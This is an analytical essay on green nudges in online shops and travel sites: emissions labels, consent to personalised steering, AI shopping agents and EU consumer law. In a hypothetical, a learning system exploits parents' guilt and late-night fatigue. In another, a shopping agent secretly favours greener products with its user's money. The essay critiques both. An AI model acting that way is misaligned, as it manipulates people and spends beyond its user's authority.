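Shier and colleagues asked people what "-26% emissions" means on a flight from Dublin to Malta. Nearly 65% thought it compared the flight only with other non-stop flights. Just 16% knew that the comparison includes routes with stops, and people who had seen such labels before did no better. They misunderstood the label even though Google explains on its help page that it compares flights with the route's median.

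### How both results can be true

The American study found that emissions disclosure changes bookings, while the Irish experiment found that comparisons change choices but plain figures don't. One reason for the difference is that "disclosure" in the American study covers whatever the seven sites displayed, and Travalyst lets each partner decide whether to show a number, a flag or something else. The booking data can't separate the effects of these designs.

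The American effect is also small. At the estimated rates, a flight with 20% lower emissions would attract about 4.6% more demand before disclosure and 5.6% more afterwards. An experiment with 250 people per group could not detect a one-percent change in a flight's bookings. The American average includes travellers who booked without seeing an emissions estimate, so the effect on those who did see one was probably larger.

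The most important difference is that Lohawala and Teng compared flights on the same route, where the flight with the lower percentage also has the lower kilogram figure. Someone who misunderstands the label will therefore still pick a cleaner flight. The Irish travel agents chose between cities, where a flight with a lower percentage can have a higher kilogram figure. A study of choices within routes would not reveal this mistake even if it were common.

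A British experiment seems harder to reconcile with the Irish one. In the Department for Transport's *Exploring the effect of carbon labels on consumer flight choices* (2024), 6,176 people chose between imaginary flights. Showing emissions in kilograms increased choices of the lowest-emission flight by 44%, and the most effective label, a five-point rating, increased them by 75%. Shier and colleagues note that earlier studies like this one used simplified choices and prompted people to think about the environment. Plain figures may mainly influence people who are already thinking about emissions. The British labels also did not meaningfully improve understanding of flying's climate impact.

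### A "40% lower" flight that emits more

Suppose a traveller wants a week in the sun and hasn't decided where to go. A search site offers these two flights:

| | Flight to a distant island | Flight to a nearby coast |
|---|---|---|
| Median for the route | 1,000 kg | 150 kg |
| This flight | 600 kg | 150 kg |
| Label | "40% lower" | none |

Both labels are correct, since the second flight is exactly typical for its route. But the flight with the green label emits four times as much as the unmarked one, so a traveller who picks it to protect the climate adds 450 kilograms of emissions each way.

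The label could also mislead someone who has already decided on the island. Suppose the route has one direct flight, which emits 600 kilograms, and four itineraries with stops, which emit 950, 1,000, 1,050 and 1,100. The median is 1,000, so the direct flight is labelled "40% lower". That is useful to someone who was considering a stopover. Someone who always flies direct would have booked this flight anyway, but the label may lead her to think that the aircraft is unusually clean.

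The Irish experiment used real figures much like these. The cleanest Tokyo flights emitted 533 kilograms each way, about 41% below the median in one direction and 43% below it in the other. The cleanest Lisbon flights emitted 108 kilograms, about a fifth as much, but were only 19% and 21% below their medians.

The tree comparison exaggerates in another way. Participants read that choosing the cleanest Lisbon flight would avoid as much carbon dioxide as 1,520 trees absorb in a day, which is about 25 kilograms. At the same rate, roughly four trees would absorb that much in a year, a comparison that is just as accurate but much less impressive.

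### What this means for the green badge

Design B can mislead in the same way as the percentages, because it compares each product only with others in its category. Suppose the median patio heater causes 3,000 kilograms of emissions over its life and the median wool blanket causes 20. Design B would give a badge to a heater at 2,800 kilograms but not to a blanket at 22. A shopper who wants to sit outside on cool evenings could buy the heater because of its badge, even though the blanket would cause less than a hundredth of the emissions.

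Stating the cut-off beside the badge would help some shoppers but might not be enough. The Irish travel agents had the correct number of kilograms next to each percentage, and many followed the percentage anyway. Under Noggle's salience test, a shop may draw attention to a fact in proportion to its importance, but a badge can make a small difference within a category more noticeable than a much larger one between categories.

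The shop could test whether the badge misleads customers by showing some of them the badge and others the plain figures, then asking both groups which of two products causes more emissions. Some pairs should come from the same category and others from different categories. If the badge makes people's answers less accurate, it is misleading them, even if it also increases sales of greener kettles. The shop could then limit the badge to comparisons where it helps, or leave it off categories such as patio heaters.

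A false belief created by the badge may do no harm if it leads a buyer to choose the greener of two equally priced kettles. But it can also lead her to pay more for a benefit she overestimates, or make her feel free to buy something she would otherwise have gone without. In the British experiment, 13% to 15% of participants said the flight labels made them feel they could fly more often.

The labels may not lead people to take extra trips, but even a few would matter. The cleanest return trip to Lisbon in the Irish experiment emitted 216 kilograms, more than four times the 47 kilograms that the average participant saved with the tree labels. If a little more than one traveller in five took an extra trip like this because of the labels, overall emissions would rise.

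### Booking.com's green leaves

Booking.com, an Amsterdam-based travel site, introduced a "Travel Sustainable" badge for accommodation in 2021. According to Sustainable Hotel News' *Booking.com drops Travel Sustainable programme to focus on third-party certification*, the company promoted it as a "credible, globally relevant sustainability measure". By 2024, listings carried green leaves and scores from 1 to 3+. Skift (2024) reported that the company began removing them on 25 March 2024 in response to the Dutch consumer regulator.

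The regulator, the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets or ACM, had four objections:

- The name and the leaves implied that travelling and staying at these places was sustainable, which was incorrect.
- Places without leaves could appear to have made no effort at all.
- Booking.com did not explain clearly enough what the scores were based on.
- Some of the listed measures brought no significant benefit. Hotels got credit for eliminating single-use plastic, for example, although EU law already prohibited it.

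Only the third objection is mainly about transparency. Explaining the scores more clearly would not have made the name accurate or justified hotels in claiming credit for obeying the law. The first objection also concerns the journey, which a hotel's score can't cover. Travalyst notes that flying typically causes the largest share of a holiday's emissions, so a leaf on a distant hotel could reassure a guest about a trip despite the harm done by the flight.

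The second objection applies to design B even when every badge is correct. A kettle without a badge may have emissions just above the median, or its manufacturer may never have sent the shop any data. Shoppers can't tell either case from a very polluting kettle. The shop could reduce the problem by marking missing data as "unknown", as Google does for flights it can't assess.

Booking.com withdrew the programme worldwide after talks with the regulator. It agreed to stop using the name, the scores and the leaves, and began work on a system based on certification by outside bodies. Certification gives the site less control over who qualifies, but the site can still mislead consumers if it claims more than the certificate covers.

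### Green claims written by AI

Halimeh and colleagues audited the AI-written explanations in the coffee and hotel experiment and found that only 0.8% overstated the facts. But at that rate, a shop that published a million explanations would exaggerate in about 8,000 of them.

The audit may also have been too lenient. One framed claim was that a certified hotel "actively reduces environmental harm". A stay there may do less harm than a stay at an ordinary hotel, but it doesn't reduce harm compared with staying at home. The Dutch regulator, ACM, objected to "Travel Sustainable" for much the same reason. It also got the travel agency Captain Cruise to remove unsupported descriptions of its cruises, including the Dutch for "environmentally-friendly trip". A language model told to promote greener products can easily write phrases like these, so an accuracy check should cover what a sentence implies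 as well as the attribute it names.

Better data alone won't stop green claims from misleading people. Google lets AI agents retrieve emissions estimates from the Travel Impact Model, including the typical emissions for a route. An assistant could use them to tell an undecided traveller that her estimated emissions would be 108 kilograms each way to Lisbon and at least 533 to Tokyo. But it could also use them to recommend the Tokyo flight as "43% lower". The numbers would be correct in both cases, but the traveller wouldn't see a list of other flights that might make her doubt the recommendation.

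Claims about other buyers can also mislead, even when they match the sales records. Suppose 700 of 1,000 customers leave design C's greener delivery preselected, although only 300 would have ticked the box themselves. If the shop then has a language model write "70% of our customers chose greener delivery", readers will assume that most people wanted it. To support that claim, the shop would need to count choices on a page where neither option was preselected.

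### Sellers who profit from the badge

A seller who earns more from products with green badges has a reason to choose the comparison that makes its products look greenest. Suppose a shop gives badges to kettles with below-median emissions. A kettle that causes 55 kilograms of emissions doesn't qualify if the median is 50. If the shop creates a separate category for large glass kettles, with a median of 60, the same kettle qualifies. Both results are accurate for the category used. Software that tests different categories and keeps those with the highest sales can select the flattering one even if nobody at the shop intends to mislead customers.

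Travel sites can have a similar conflict of interest. A site that takes a percentage of the fare earns more from a ticket to Tokyo than from one to Lisbon, so it has little financial reason to correct travellers who misread the labels. Shier and colleagues observe that the airline industry depends on growing traffic, whereas emissions labels influence which flight people choose without reducing how much they fly.

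A shop that profits from selling efficient kettles shouldn't be the only judge of its own green badge, although the profit may be reasonable and doesn't make the shop's claims false. An outside body could set the categories and cut-offs before anyone sees their effect on sales, and the shop could publish each product's emissions for others to check. The shop's managers would also have to accept results they don't like, such as a test showing that the badge that sells the most products leaves customers worse at recognising the greener one.

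## Consent to personalised and delegated steering

An outside body can check a green badge that every visitor sees, but it can't check in advance every sentence a language model will write for individual visitors. The shop might therefore ask visitors whether they agree to be steered. Consent often makes acceptable something that would otherwise be wrong, such as surgery. But a patient agrees to a particular operation, whereas personalised software keeps changing what it does to people after they have agreed.

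### What personalisation adds

A nudge that treats everyone alike suits some people badly. Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, gives the example of a speed hump, which slows down ambulances as well as reckless drivers. Design C has the same fault, because it preselects the greener delivery even for customers who would rather keep their euro. Software that could identify these customers could choose not to preselect it for them.

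Yeung contrasts the speed hump with Google Maps. Drivers don't have to follow the app's directions, but when they take a different turning, it works out a new route. A hypernudge changes what a person sees as that person's behaviour changes. It also passes the data back to the company, which may reuse it for other purposes. Finally, it adjusts each person's page in light of trends among all users, so a customer's page can change because of what strangers did.

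The economist Mills (2022) argues in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge* that personalisation alone doesn't make a hypernudge. One American programme sent high-school students text messages about their financial aid applications, and needed only a short script to tailor the wording to each student's progress. Mills reserves the term "hypernudge" for a system of nudges that changes in response to feedback, and identifies three burdens that such a system places on people.

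The first burden is avoidance. A speed hump does nothing more to a driver who ignores it, but a hypernudging system can respond to each refusal with another nudge, and often the only way to stop it is to give up the service. The second is understanding, because even an interested user can't follow a system with thousands of parts. In 2013 the engineering manager of Facebook's News Feed said that it used up to 100,000 variables. The third is experimentation, because a system can learn which nudges work on which people only by trying them out on users. Mills cites a report that Google Maps deliberately sends some drivers on slower routes to collect data about poorly mapped roads.

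All three burdens make consent harder to give. To consent to something, people need to know roughly what it is and be able to stop it later. They also may not have meant to take part in experiments.

### How design D could learn to use guilt and fatigue

Suppose the shop hands design D, the sentence written by a language model, to a system that learns by trial and error. The managers give it one goal: it earns a point whenever a visitor buys a greener product. One round might go like this:

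1. Profile: a woman is looking at kettles on her phone at 11 p.m. The shop's records show that she has bought children's cups.
2. Message: the system picks a sentence to show her. It may be about emissions, about other buyers, or about the world her children will grow up in.
3. Response: she buys the greener kettle, buys another one, or leaves.
4. Update: the system becomes more likely to show that sentence to similar visitors if she bought the greener kettle, and less likely if she didn't.

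Suppose the system shows each of three sentences to 1,000 parents. The greener kettle sells to 200 of those who read about emissions, 240 of those who read about other buyers and 310 of those who read about their children. The system has no concept of guilt, but it will soon show most parents the third sentence because it has found that this sentence sells more kettles to people who have bought children's cups.

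The system could come to exploit fatigue in the same way. A second prompt after a refusal might change few minds at noon but many at 11 p.m., on the fifth screen of a checkout. The system would then show second prompts only late at night. Its records would contain the hour and the number of screens. No manager would have written a rule about tired people, and the sales report would show managers only that more customers were choosing greener kettles.

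In Faraoni's example, an advertiser knows that pictures of babies move some people, while an AI system could learn that one particular woman is pregnant, how often a picture of a baby has led her to buy something, and what else was happening when it did.

The managers could subtract points for returns and complaints, but a parent who bought a kettle out of guilt may well keep it and never complain. Forbidding the system to mention children would be more effective, though the system might learn to use "the next generation" to almost the same effect. Withholding the time of day and any family data from the system would also help. Auditors checking its output afterwards need enough similar cases to recognise an anomaly, and *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* points out that highly individual content makes such comparisons hard.

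No experiment described so far has shown a green shop's system learning to do this, and pooled studies have not found that personalisation makes green nudges more effective. But a customer who consents today would be agreeing to whatever the system later learns to do.

### Five kinds of consent

People who defend steering by appeal to consent may have quite different things in mind.

| Kind of consent | What the customer does | What it would license |
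|---|---|---|
| Using the service | Keeps shopping on the site | Steering that visitors to such a site expect |
| Accepting terms | Clicks "accept" once | Whatever the terms describe |
| Opting in | Says yes to a particular nudge | That nudge, for its stated purpose |
| Hypothetical consent | Nothing, but would agree if informed and asked | Nudges that fit the customer's informed wishes |
| Collective consent | Belongs to a group that decides together | Nudges that the group approves for its members |

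Using a service is good evidence of consent to steering when steering is what the person came for, as when someone opens a map application for directions. A visitor to the kettle shop came for a kettle, but she knows that shops promote some goods over others. By staying, she arguably accepts a prominent display of efficient kettles, but she doesn't accept a system that waits until she is tired to promote them, because she has no reason to suspect it exists.

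Hardly anyone reads the terms they accept, though accepting them seems a more explicit form of consent. Yeung cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy one meets would take 244 hours a year. Shorter terms don't solve the problem, because a summary that people can absorb leaves out the details they would need to judge the practice. Sometimes the company doesn't yet know those details. Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see whether emotions spread between them, and said that they had consented by accepting its terms. Yeung replies that they could not reasonably have expected such an experiment, and that Facebook had probably not thought of it when they signed up.

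She also argues that agreeing to the use of one's data doesn't waive the separate right not to be deceived. Waiving that right would take specific consent to the technique. Her example is a sign at a cafeteria entrance explaining that the manager has displayed the healthier food more prominently so that customers are more likely to choose it. Customers who read the sign and stay have plausibly consented to the technique, particularly if they could easily eat elsewhere.

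A vague notice wouldn't achieve this. "We personalise messages to encourage greener purchases" is true of the learning system but doesn't warn a parent about the sentence on her children's future. A better notice would read, "You are seeing this because you have bought children's products and messages about children often persuade parents." If Design D has no data behind it, a notice specific enough to authorise it would have to admit that the shop makes up its claims about other buyers, and customers who read that would have no reason to believe the claims.

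Hypothetical consent, the claim that customers would agree to a nudge if they understood it, is popular with designers because they don't have to ask anyone. Researchers can test such claims. Ghesla, Grieder and Schubert (2019), in *Nudging the Poor and the Rich*, compared the electricity contracts that Swiss households held under a green default with those the same households chose in a survey without one. The default reduced greenhouse gas emissions but led poorer households to pay more for their electricity. A claim about what "customers" would have chosen can hide such differences between households.

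A supplier also cannot infer consent from people keeping a default. Kaiser, Bernauer and colleagues (2020) found in *The Power of Green Defaults* that green electricity defaults in Germany also work for people who aren't concerned about climate change.

Correctly guessing that someone would agree does not give you their permission. If a neighbour borrows my car without asking, I can object even though I would have said yes. In an emergency there may be no time to ask, but a shop can ask at the checkout. Hypothetical consent is more useful for ruling nudges out. If most parents would object to the sentence about their children once they knew why they were seeing it, the shop has a strong reason to drop it.

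### An experiment on choosing one's own default

Opting in avoids most of these problems because the customer agrees to a nudge that has just been described. Some designers fear that asking for consent would remove most of the nudge's effect. In *Empowering Consumers to Make Environmentally Sustainable Online Shopping Decisions* (2022), Michels, Ochmann and colleagues tested this with 323 people in the United Kingdom.

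Participants picked an item of clothing in a mock online shop and could then add three green shipping options: delivery within three working days instead of one, reused packaging, and a carbon offset for 27 pence. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the checkout. In the control version all the boxes were empty, and in the default version all were ticked. In the active-choice version people had to answer yes or no to each option before they could continue.

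The fourth version was a self-nudge. Before shopping, participants read that people who care about the environment often fail to act on that concern, and that preselecting green options helps because many people don't bother to change what is already ticked. The shop then asked whether it should preselect the green options for them. Of the 71 people in this group, 59 (83.1%) said yes.

| Checkout | People | Green options chosen, out of 3 | Shop's ethics rating, against control | Feeling of empowerment, against control |
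|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty boxes (control) | 99 | 2.11 | – | – |
| Default | 83 | 2.57 | 0.34 lower | 0.24 lower, borderline |
| Active choice | 70 | 2.47 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Self-nudge | 71 | 2.49 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Participants in all three interventions chose more green options than the control group, which chose 2.11 on average. The increases were 17% to 22%, but Michels and colleagues report 75% to 96%. They seem to have divided by 0.56, the constant in their statistical model, instead of by the control group's average.

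The default produced the largest gain, but the three interventions did not differ significantly, and Michels and colleagues conclude that they were equally effective. With groups this small, the default could still have a moderate advantage. Even so, a shop that replaced design C with two empty boxes and required customers to tick one might lose little of the effect, and customers might think better of it.

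The self-nudge offers a more direct test of consent. People who accepted it saw the same ticked boxes as people in the default group, but had agreed to them first. The model's estimates imply that they rated the shop's ethics 0.07 points below the control group's rating, compared with 0.34 points below for people who had the default imposed on them. Being asked may remove most of the resentment, but the estimate is too imprecise to establish this. The people who accepted may also have liked green defaults anyway, since those with stronger environmental values were more likely to accept.

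The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody waited longer for a parcel or paid the 27 pence. This may be why even the control group chose more than two of the three options. In the T-shirt experiment by Horneber and colleagues, where money was at stake, most people accepted a self-nudge but did not clearly buy more of the greener, costlier shirts. A self-nudge may help people choose green options that cost little without persuading them to buy expensive products.

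Asking for consent can also steer people. The text in the fourth version presented the default as a remedy for a common failing and gave no reasons to refuse it. As with disclosure notices, a shop could keep whichever invitation produces the most sales.

Customers cannot realistically opt in to every nudge when a language model writes a new sentence for each page. They would soon click "yes" without reading. The shop could instead ask permission for types of influence, with questions such as "May we remind you of greener delivery?" or "May we show you what other customers chose?" The permission would cover only those types and should lapse after a few months, since the system and the customer's wishes may both have changed by then.

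### Bartmann's self-governance

If asking every individual is too much trouble, perhaps people can decide together. Bartmann (2022), in *The Ethics of AI-Powered Climate Nudging*, argues that what troubles people about nudging is the asymmetry between those who nudge and those whom they nudge. Someone in an allegedly superior position interferes with other people's decisions. A society can avoid this if it nudges itself, which Bartmann calls self-governance. It has to meet at least three conditions:

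- Symmetry: the people who initiate or approve the nudge, or whose representatives do, are the people it affects.
- Democracy: the nudge has a democratic mandate, with public debate and approval.
- Transparency: everyone can, in principle, identify the nudge and learn how it works.

A school cafeteria would meet these conditions if students, parents and teachers decided together to make the menu healthier, then arranged the food openly and ran an information campaign about it.

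Bartmann's real example is Schönau, a small town in the Black Forest. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, parents there started an initiative against nuclear power. According to EWS Schönau's *Who We Are*, the local grid operator obstructed their efforts to save energy, so they decided to acquire the grid. They founded EWS to do this. The company won a public vote, took over the supply and made mostly renewable electricity the default. Customers could opt out, but by 2006 almost all the town's households were using green energy. Bartmann concludes that the citizens were in effect nudging themselves.

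He also applies his conditions to Google Flights, which puts a green badge on flights with lower emissions. He accepts that the democracy condition "does not really apply", because the badge comes from a private firm and nobody has to use the site. He thinks this makes the other two conditions more important. He considers both met, because the site shows users that emissions affect how it presents flights, and they use it voluntarily.

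This concession weakens the theory for online shops. Neither travellers nor their representatives initiated or approved the badge, so it doesn't meet the symmetry condition as Bartmann first states it. He treats the condition as met when people knowingly use the service, because he then counts them as nudging themselves. This is consent by use plus transparency. His version also requires users to understand the nudge, and most participants in the Irish flight experiment misunderstood what the percentage on such a label compares. A traveller who books a flight to a distant island because she misreads its badge can hardly be counted as nudging herself toward lower emissions.

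The learning version of design D doesn't allow even this weaker form of self-governance, because visitors don't know they are in a trial and nobody can tell them why the sentence they see works.

### Whether a majority can consent for a dissenter

Schönau was more divided than Bartmann's summary suggests. In 1990 the town council extended the old operator's contract early. Residents forced a referendum and overturned the decision in October 1991, according to the P2P Foundation. Opponents then called a second referendum, which the initiative won in March 1996, and EWS took over the grid in July 1997. The initiative won the second vote with 52%, according to fluter's *Die Kraftprobe*. Nearly half of those who voted therefore did not want EWS to run the grid, so it is hard to describe the change as a nudge they chose for themselves.

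It is also unclear how far the majority approved the default. The referendums decided who would run the grid, and people had several reasons to support EWS. fluter suggests that some residents may have cared less about the environment than about defeating a powerful opponent for once. One man told Michael Sladek, who founded EWS with Ursula Sladek, after the vote that for the first time in his life he was one of the winners. Campaigners can also sway a vote with emotion and small gifts, just as a shop can sway a purchase. The Sladeks went door to door with home-made jam in jars labelled with a large "Nein", because voting no meant keeping EWS.

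A majority can still have authority over people who disagree. Those who lose an election have to pay the new government's taxes, though it would be odd to say they consented to them. If the vote binds them, it is because they had an equal say, could argue their case in public and may try to reverse the result later. Schönau did well by these standards, since the opponents forced a second vote. Even so, the vote couldn't entitle EWS to lie to the 48% about what their electricity cost.

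Dissenters in Schönau had to accept the new grid operator, because a town can't sensibly run separate grids for people who disagree, but they could opt out of the green tariff. That makes the default much easier to defend than a compulsory tariff, provided that they knew they could switch and could do so without much trouble.

Suppose the kettle shop surveys its customers and 70% approve of preselecting greener delivery. This gives the shop no authority over the other 30%. The customers are not a political community, they didn't debate the question, and most will never hear about the survey. Majority rule is for questions that people must settle together. The customers don't need to settle this one together, because the shop can preselect greener delivery for those who ask for it and leave the boxes empty for the rest.

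A vote would make more sense for rules that can't differ between customers, such as which kinds of appeal the system may test. Trials affect everyone who might be in them, and what the system learns from parents who agree to a trial will shape what it shows to parents who don't. A panel of customers could forbid appeals to guilt about children. If the panel approved a harmless appeal, that would be useful evidence that people accept it, but each customer should still be able to switch that appeal off.

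### When an AI agent does the shopping

Many people now delegate shopping to AI agents, programs that search, compare and sometimes buy for them, so they may not see the product page themselves. Delegation could protect people from some kinds of steering, because an agent doesn't get tired and its user can tell it to ignore badges and compare the emissions figures.

But presentation also affects agents. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) cites experiments in which agents were more susceptible than people to choice architecture designed for people. It defines a mecha-nudge as a change in how choices are presented that systematically influences AI agents without making the page materially worse for humans. For example, a seller might add "high customer satisfaction" to a listing. A human who can read the reviews may ignore the phrase, but it may sway an agent.

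A mecha-nudge leaves the agent's options open, unlike prompt injection, in which someone inserts instructions that override the agent's task. It also differs from ordinary search engine optimisation, which affects the results that a human then chooses from. A mecha-nudge can be unintentional, for example when a seller copies the wording of successful competitors.

To look for mecha-nudges, Frey and Ethayarajh analysed more than six million product listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers whose goods people can buy directly inside ChatGPT. A language model, GPT-5-mini, decided whether to select or pass over each product. The researchers then trained another model to predict these decisions, once with the text of the listing and once without it. The improvement in prediction shows how much usable information the text contains about the agent's decision. They measure it in bits:

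usable information = uncertainty without the listing − uncertainty with the listing

"Select" and "pass" decisions were equally common, so without the listing, a decision is as uncertain as a coin toss, and a listing that predicted it perfectly would provide one bit of information. Listings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 provided 0.645 bits. Later listings provided 0.143 bits more, about 40% of the maximum possible increase of 0.355 bits. The probability that the predicting model typically assigned to the correct decision rose from about 78% to about 86%.

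Frey and Ethayarajh also asked people to judge the listings. The information usable by humans barely changed, falling by 0.015 bits (interval −0.044 to +0.014). Rewriting old listings with a language model raised the information usable by machines by only 0.018 bits, so AI-polished prose doesn't explain the increase. The increase was larger than average for electronics and absent for art and collectibles, where buyers tend to dislike the use of AI.

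These results show that agents' decisions about listings have become easier to predict, which doesn't mean that agents buy more. Words such as "junk" made the model's decisions more predictable by making rejection more certain. The data are observational, so something other than the arrival of AI agents may have changed the listings. The study did not single out green products, but it suggests that sellers can change what agents respond to while human shoppers notice almost nothing.

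Sellers' influence over AI shopping agents creates a new problem for consent. A person who sends an agent to buy a kettle has agreed to let it choose, and she may accept that it will sometimes choose badly. But she hasn't agreed to let sellers influence it, and she can't object to wording she never sees. If the shop discloses its methods beside the product, only the agent reads the notice. The agent might even click "yes" when the shop asks for permission to preselect greener options, but that isn't her consent unless she has authorised the agent to give that answer.

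### Green preferences the user never stated

An agent can also favour green products when no seller has influenced it. Suppose a user asks for a reliable kettle and says nothing about the environment. The agent finds two equally good kettles and, when comparing their prices, secretly adds 50 cents per kilogram of emissions.

| | Kettle A | Kettle B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | €30 | €34 |
| Lifetime emissions | 50 kg | 40 kg |
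| Agent's charge for emissions | €25 | €20 |
| Total the agent compares | €55 | €54 |

The agent buys kettle B, and its user pays four euros more than for kettle A to avoid ten kilograms of emissions, or 400 euros a tonne. If the agent had valued avoided emissions at 100 euros a tonne, it would have bought kettle A. A hundred such purchases a year would cost the user an extra 400 euros, and she might never notice because she sees only the products that arrive.

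A company that builds a shopping agent might give it a hidden preference for green products because it sincerely wants to cut emissions. A shop has some freedom to promote greener goods because it is arranging its own shelves. The company can't use that defence, because its agent is spending a user's money and has been instructed to serve that user. The company could instead advertise an assistant that favours low-emission products and state how much extra it will pay for them. People who chose that assistant would have meaningfully consented.

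The agent could also have inferred the preference from her past purchases. This is hypothetical consent again, a poor substitute for actual consent when the agent can ask her. Those purchases may also reflect defaults she overlooked or choices an agent made for her.

If the preference came from the wording of a listing, nobody with the right to decide has approved it. The seller wanted the sale but can't consent on the buyer's behalf.

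An agent needs its user's consent to spend her money on reducing emissions. The people harmed by emissions never consented to them, which is a reason for the agent to mention the greener kettle, or for a government to tax carbon. But it doesn't give the agent authority to spend the user's money on reducing that harm without telling her.

A shopping agent has to fill some gaps in its instructions, because having to specify everything would defeat the purpose of delegating. If two kettles are equally good and cost the same, the agent can choose the one with lower emissions without making the user worse off. If the greener kettle costs more, the agent needs an instruction. It could ask the user once how much extra she is willing to pay for lower emissions, apply that limit to later purchases and list the extra cost on each receipt. If her limit were two euros and the greener kettle cost more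 than two euros extra, the agent would buy the cheaper kettle and tell her about the greener one.

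## What regulators prohibit, permit and require

EU law has no special category for green nudges. A shop that steers buyers toward low-emission kettles must follow the same rules as one that steers them toward its most profitable ones. The AI Act carries the largest fines but applies to very few green nudges. Older consumer laws apply to many more, and one of them probably entitles buyers to reclaim the extra euro in design C, the preselected greener delivery.

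### The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that manipulate or deceive people into significantly harmful decisions. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published that month, explains how the Commission interprets the ban, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly.

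The ban applies only if several conditions are all met. Someone must market or use an AI system, so the ban doesn't cover a box that a programmer has pre-ticked for everyone. The system must also use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Subliminal techniques work outside awareness, manipulative ones typically exploit biases or moments of weakness, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information.

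The Commission interprets these techniques broadly. Its examples of subliminal techniques include drawing people's attention to one thing so that they overlook another. A critic could argue that design B, the green badge, does this if it distracts buyers from a high price.

The guidelines cover manipulation that nobody intended, such as when a system learns manipulative techniques from its training. This could include a version of design D that learns to make parents feel guilty. The Commission is more lenient toward a system that incidentally generates false information, provided its maker has warned users and built in safeguards. This leniency would hardly excuse a shop that tells a language model to report what other customers did but gives it no sales records.

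The technique must also distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently. A minor influence is not enough. The Commission considers a decision informed only if the person knows the available options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. Authorities normally assess the effect on the average member of the targeted group, but they may assess the effect on a particular person when the system tailors its messages to individuals.

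Influence that falls short of prohibited manipulation is "lawful persuasion", which Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes as transparent and respectful of people's autonomy. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* adds that complying with data-protection law should reduce the risk that personalised advertising counts as manipulation.

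Most green nudges fall outside the ban because they don't meet its last condition, that the distorted behaviour causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission considers how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But the effect on each individual must be significant, so a nudge that costs 100,000 buyers a euro each doesn't meet the condition.

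Green steering is more likely to fall under the ban when the purchase is large. If a choice engine's hidden carbon price led a poor household to spend $1,500 more on a car, a regulator could reasonably consider that significant financial harm.

A good motive wouldn't protect the engine's maker, because the guidelines state that neither the maker nor the user of a manipulative system needs to intend harm. Privacy World nevertheless reads the guidelines as requiring an intention to cause harm, which might permit manipulation for the consumer's own benefit.

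Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and only where there is significant harm. A system that sends prompts to tired shoppers at 11 p.m. would probably fall outside both bans.

### Misleading and aggressive selling

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 sets a much lower threshold. It bans misleading and aggressive practices, along with a list of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. The AI Act's wording about impaired decisions comes from this directive, which does not require significant harm. A practice meets this threshold if it is likely to make an average consumer take a decision about a purchase that she would not otherwise have taken, and authorities don't have to find anyone who actually did.

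Design D plainly breaks this law when no data support its claim about other buyers. The directive also lets courts and authorities require traders to prove their factual claims, so a shop may have to show that most buyers did what it says they did. An accurate claim can also break the law, for example if it counts customers who left a pre-ticked box unchanged as having chosen greener delivery.

Two rulings by the Court of Justice matter for AI-written claims. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), an Austrian travel agency advertised exclusive rights to certain hotels, relying on contracts that the hotels then broke. The court held that a misleading practice is unfair even if the trader took proper care. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a cable company gave a single customer the wrong billing date by mistake. The court held that one false statement to one consumer can be a misleading practice, even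 if unintended. A shop therefore can't defend a false claim made up by its AI on the grounds that only one visitor saw it.

The directive's "average consumer" is reasonably well informed and observant, but the Court of Justice held in *Compass Banca* (2024) that constraints such as cognitive biases can still impair this consumer's decisions. The case concerned a lender that offered customers unrelated insurance together with their loans. The court did not treat this joint presentation as unfair in itself, so critics can't assume that framing is illegal merely because it exploits a bias.

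A true message that makes parents feel guilty is harder to challenge. It would probably have to qualify as an aggressive practice, which requires harassment, coercion or undue influence. A single sentence about the world their children will inherit is unlikely to amount to any of these.

### Green badges and claims since September 2026

The Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition Directive, adopted in 2024, added several green claims to the list of practices that are always unfair. Member states have had to apply the new rules since 27 September 2026. Traders may no longer:

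- display a sustainability label that doesn't come from a public authority or rest on a certification scheme
- make a generic claim such as "eco-friendly" or "green" unless they can show recognised excellent environmental performance
- make a claim about a whole product that is true of only one part or aspect of it
- claim that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive climate impact because someone has offset its emissions
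- present something the law requires of every such product as a special feature of their own offer

Design B probably breaks the rule on labels. The directive defines a sustainability label broadly, as any voluntary mark that sets a product apart and promotes it by its environmental or social characteristics, so a green badge counts. A valid certification scheme must publish its requirements, accept any trader that meets them and have an independent third party monitor compliance. If a shop calculates a median and awards badges itself, accurate figures alone do not meet any of these conditions.

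The managers could instead display an official label, such as the EU Ecolabel, on products that have earned it. They could also replace the badge with a specific claim, such as "lower lifetime emissions than half the kettles we sell", if it is accurate and doesn't mislead. The shop would have to justify a generic phrase such as "environmentally friendly" even if a language model wrote it.

Booking.com withdrew its green leaf labels in 2024. The rules would now explicitly prohibit it from awarding itself such labels and from taking credit for doing what the law already requires. The regulator no longer has to show that these practices are likely to change anyone's decision.

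Design A, the plain emissions figure, is permitted if the shop can support its numbers. Under the directive, material information about a trader's service that compares products' environmental characteristics includes the method of comparison, the products and suppliers compared, and the measures that keep the data up to date. Leaving these out can be a misleading omission.

The directive also requires online sellers to tell buyers about environmentally friendly delivery options where available. The shop therefore has to mention the greener delivery in design C, but it should explain why it is greener, for example because the parcel travels in an electric van.

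### Preselected boxes that cost money

Article 22 of the Consumer Rights Directive requires a trader to get the buyer's express consent to any payment on top of the price of the main contract. If the trader infers consent from a default option that the buyer must reject to avoid the payment, the buyer can get the money back.

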